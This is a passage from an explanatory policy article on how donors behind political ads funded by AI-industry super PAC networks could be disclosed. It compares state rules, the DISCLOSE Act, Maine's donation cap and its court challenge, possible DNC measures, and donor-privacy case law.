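Washington State requires ads to disclose donors one step further back. An independent ad must list the sponsor's five largest contributors. If any of those is a political committee, the ad must also list the three largest donors to such committees, excluding other committees. A Think Big ad would name Leading the Future and some combination of Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans.

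The same notice would reveal less about who funded an ad from Jobs and Democracy. It would name Public First Action but not its donors, because the notice doesn't cover donors to a nonprofit. In the example, it would likewise name the group the investor gave to, but not the investor.

### The DISCLOSE Act

The DISCLOSE Act would apply to presidential elections. It would require super PACs, 501(c) nonprofits, companies and other groups that spend more than $10,000 on elections to name donors who gave more than $10,000, according to *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office. These groups would also have to report their spending to the FEC within 24 hours and name their largest recent donors in their ads, according to the official summary on govinfo.

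Representative Pappas's office, which announced the House version, says the bill would stop groups from using transfers to hide the original contributor. Earlier versions would have done this by treating some transfers as election spending. A nonprofit would have had to report its own large donors if it paid another group and suggested using the money for election ads, or had reason to know that the group bought such ads. The investor's name would then appear in the nonprofit's report, but a reader would still have to connect several reports to link the investor to the ad.

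Those versions also let a nonprofit keep a separate account for election spending and name only the donors to that account. This protects people who gave for other work, and it partly solves the pooling problem because the nonprofit has to separate the money before spending it.

The Senate bill, S. 3991, has dozens of sponsors, including Cory Booker and Mark Kelly. Govinfo's *Democracy Is Strengthened by Casting Light On Spending in Elections Act* (2026) records no action after the bill's introduction on 4 March 2026. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

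| Rule | Groups or people named on the ad | How far public reports reach |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal law | Party arm | The nonprofit |
| Arizona | Party arm and investor | The investor |
| California | Party arm and central super PAC | The investor, if the nonprofit has to register and name donors |
| Washington | Party arm, central super PAC and nonprofit | At least the nonprofit |
| DISCLOSE Act, if its transfer rule works as in earlier versions | Party arm and central super PAC | The investor |

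### Would a limit on donations work better?

Maine tried to reduce large donations to super PACs instead of tracing them. In 2024 nearly 75% of its voters approved a law that bars anyone from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures in state and local races. The Maine Ethics Commission explains that the cap applies to political groups as well as individuals, so it limits transfers between committees too.

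A similar federal cap of $5,000 per calendar year would have limited Leading the Future to giving Think Big $10,000 over two calendar years, instead of $24.5 million. Under that cap, the party arm in the example would need at least 400 donors to raise $2 million in a year.

But a cap doesn't reveal anyone's name, and its effect on disclosure would depend on how the investor and the nonprofit responded. The investor could buy $2 million of ads personally, which would make the source obvious. Or the nonprofit could buy the ads itself, since the cap applies only to donations to PACs, and the public would know no more about the investor than before.

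In an opinion piece, Anika Mohapatra describes the funding of ads in a Kentucky congressional primary. A Delaware nonprofit, Tamarack Aspen, was created on 13 March 2026, and a super PAC called Kentucky 4th PAC registered three days later. The nonprofit supplied $6.7 million of the nearly $6.8 million the super PAC spent on ads. Mohapatra argues that a cap would shut down this kind of funding. A cap would have blocked that transfer, but without a disclosure rule, Tamarack Aspen might have bought the same ads directly.

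A judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine struck down the state's cap in *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* in July 2025, before the state had enforced it. The judge followed *SpeechNow* and added that a donation to a super PAC is one step further from the candidate than the super PAC's own spending.

Maine's defenders reply that the donation itself can be a bribe, even if the super PAC spends it independently. They pointed the court to two criminal cases in which candidates and donors had allegedly used a super PAC this way. At an appeals court hearing in Boston on 29 July 2026, Judge Seth Aframe suggested that a senator might do something to keep a friendly super PAC well funded, CommonWealth Beacon reported. The challengers' lawyer, Charles Miller of the Institute for Free Speech, answered that money creates a corruption problem only if a candidate controls it.

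The defenders' argument is strongest for super PACs that exist to help one candidate. Neal Katyal, who argued for the law, used such a super PAC as an example, according to News From The States (2026). The argument fits the AI networks less well because they support many candidates in both parties. A donor could still use a network's help as part of a deal, but it would be harder to infer a deal from the donation alone.

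The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. Every federal appeals court that has considered such a cap has rejected it, so a decision for Maine would make the courts disagree. NOTUS's *Maine Makes Its Legal Case for Kneecapping Super PACs* points out that this would make the Supreme Court more likely to take the case, which the law's backers want.

### What could the DNC do on its own?

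The DNC can't force an outside group to reveal its donors. The Nation (2025) suggested that state parties could require any group advertising in a primary to disclose its funding. But a party has power over its candidates, who may know no more about a group's donors than the public does. The DNC can still collect donor information that is already public and put it where voters will see it.

The easiest change would be to list a sponsor's known affiliates on the DNC's planned complaint tracker. Citation Needed already groups AI committees into networks using FEC filings, transfer records and news reports, so the information exists. The main difficulties would be staff time and arguments over who counts as an affiliate, though the DNC could avoid many of these by listing the transfers themselves, with dates and amounts. A network could stay off the list for a while by starting a new committee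 that hadn't filed any reports, and few voters would look at the list.

More people might notice an ad's original donors if the denunciation named the sponsor's largest funders. The DNC could use Washington State's method and have candidates denounce "Think Big, funded mainly by Leading the Future", followed by Leading the Future's biggest donors. FEC reports list those names. When denouncing Jobs and Democracy, candidates could say that most of its money came from a nonprofit that doesn't identify its donors.

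Staff would have to check these figures, since even Campaign Legal Center counted some of Leading the Future's money twice. Some names would also be out of date, and a new super PAC might not have filed any donor report before the first debates. Worse, a network could avoid the publicity by asking donors to give to its nonprofit instead of its super PAC, and the DNC's rule would then have made the FEC's records less useful. The DNC could reduce that incentive by making the wording for secret donors at least as unflattering as a list of names.

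To treat commonly funded committees as one organisation, the DNC would have to set a funding threshold. If it linked any committees that got more than half their money from the same source, both AI networks' Democratic arms would easily qualify. But the DNC would have to rely on funding reports that can be months old. Candidates would also make fewer statements, so the change would help voters only if each statement named the network's members and funders.

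A network could respond by having its donors give directly to each committee instead of transferring money between committees. The DNC might then treat shared donors as a link between committees, but that could connect unrelated groups that have the same wealthy supporter. It also couldn't identify shared donors where the money came from nonprofits.

Extending the pledge to every type of sponsor would cover more ads, but it wouldn't reveal who funded them. It would need less information than the present rule, because nobody would have to establish a group's tax status. It would also prevent a donor from avoiding the pledge by paying a trade association or an LLC to buy the ad. The change could be very politically damaging, since Democratic candidates would have to denounce labour unions that advertised for them. The DNC would also need a minimum amount, such as Arizona's $50,000, so that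 candidates wouldn't have to issue statements about a voter's $200 online ad. Networks could still avoid the rule by switching to text messages or ads that name no candidate.

Naming the funders would probably tell voters the most, and the DNC may be able to do it without reopening the pledge. Covering more sponsors would require an amendment. Hornedo reports that an unnamed party official has called the rules final, but that Kentucky governor Andy Beshear described "active negotiations" over them.

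### Do donors have a right to stay private?

The Supreme Court has protected donor privacy in some settings and upheld disclosure in others. In 1958 it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In *Citizens United*, which also allowed corporations to spend independently on elections, it upheld disclosure rules because they let voters know who is speaking without stopping anyone from doing so.

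The most important recent case is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money there to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors, which were supposed to stay confidential. The state said it needed the names to police fraud, but it collected them from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to start investigations. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three. It held that a disclosure rule's scope must be in proportion to the interest it serves, though the rule doesn't have to be the least intrusive option.

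Opponents of original-source laws argue that tracing money through several groups fails that test, because it can expose people who never chose to fund a particular ad. The objection is serious for the AI networks, whose ads often had nothing to do with AI. Someone who gave to Public First Action out of concern about AI safety might be named on an ad about drug companies. Arizona's notice wouldn't prevent this, since it tells donors that their money may pay for election media but not what the ads will say.

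Arizona's majority replied that donors can ask for details or refuse to let a group use their money this way. The law is also much narrower than the one in *Bonta*, because it applies only to groups that spend large sums on election media and exempts smaller donors. Three months after *Bonta*, the appeals court in Boston upheld a Rhode Island law for similar reasons. Under that law, donors could stay anonymous by giving less than $1,000 or by opting out of election spending.

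Those choices don't help someone who wants to fund election ads secretly. Arizona exempts donors who face a serious risk of physical harm, but an AI company employee who feared losing a job probably wouldn't qualify. In *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed* (2026), the Goldwater Institute welcomes the remaining free-speech claim as recognition that donors don't surrender their privacy by supporting a cause. The plaintiffs will have to show that the law burdens them in a way the constitution forbids.

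Disclosure still has a better chance in court than Maine's cap. A state can justify a limit on donations only as a way to prevent corruption or its appearance, but it can justify disclosure by the public's interest in knowing who is trying to influence an election. The Arizona plaintiffs brought no claims under the US Constitution, so their case won't settle how *Bonta* applies to disclosure laws.

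These limits on government don't bind the DNC. Naming Leading the Future's donors in a denunciation would reveal nothing new, but the donors would get far more attention if presidential candidates named them than they get from an entry in a database. The DNC would need to set a donation threshold high enough that candidates didn't single out people who had given a few hundred dollars.
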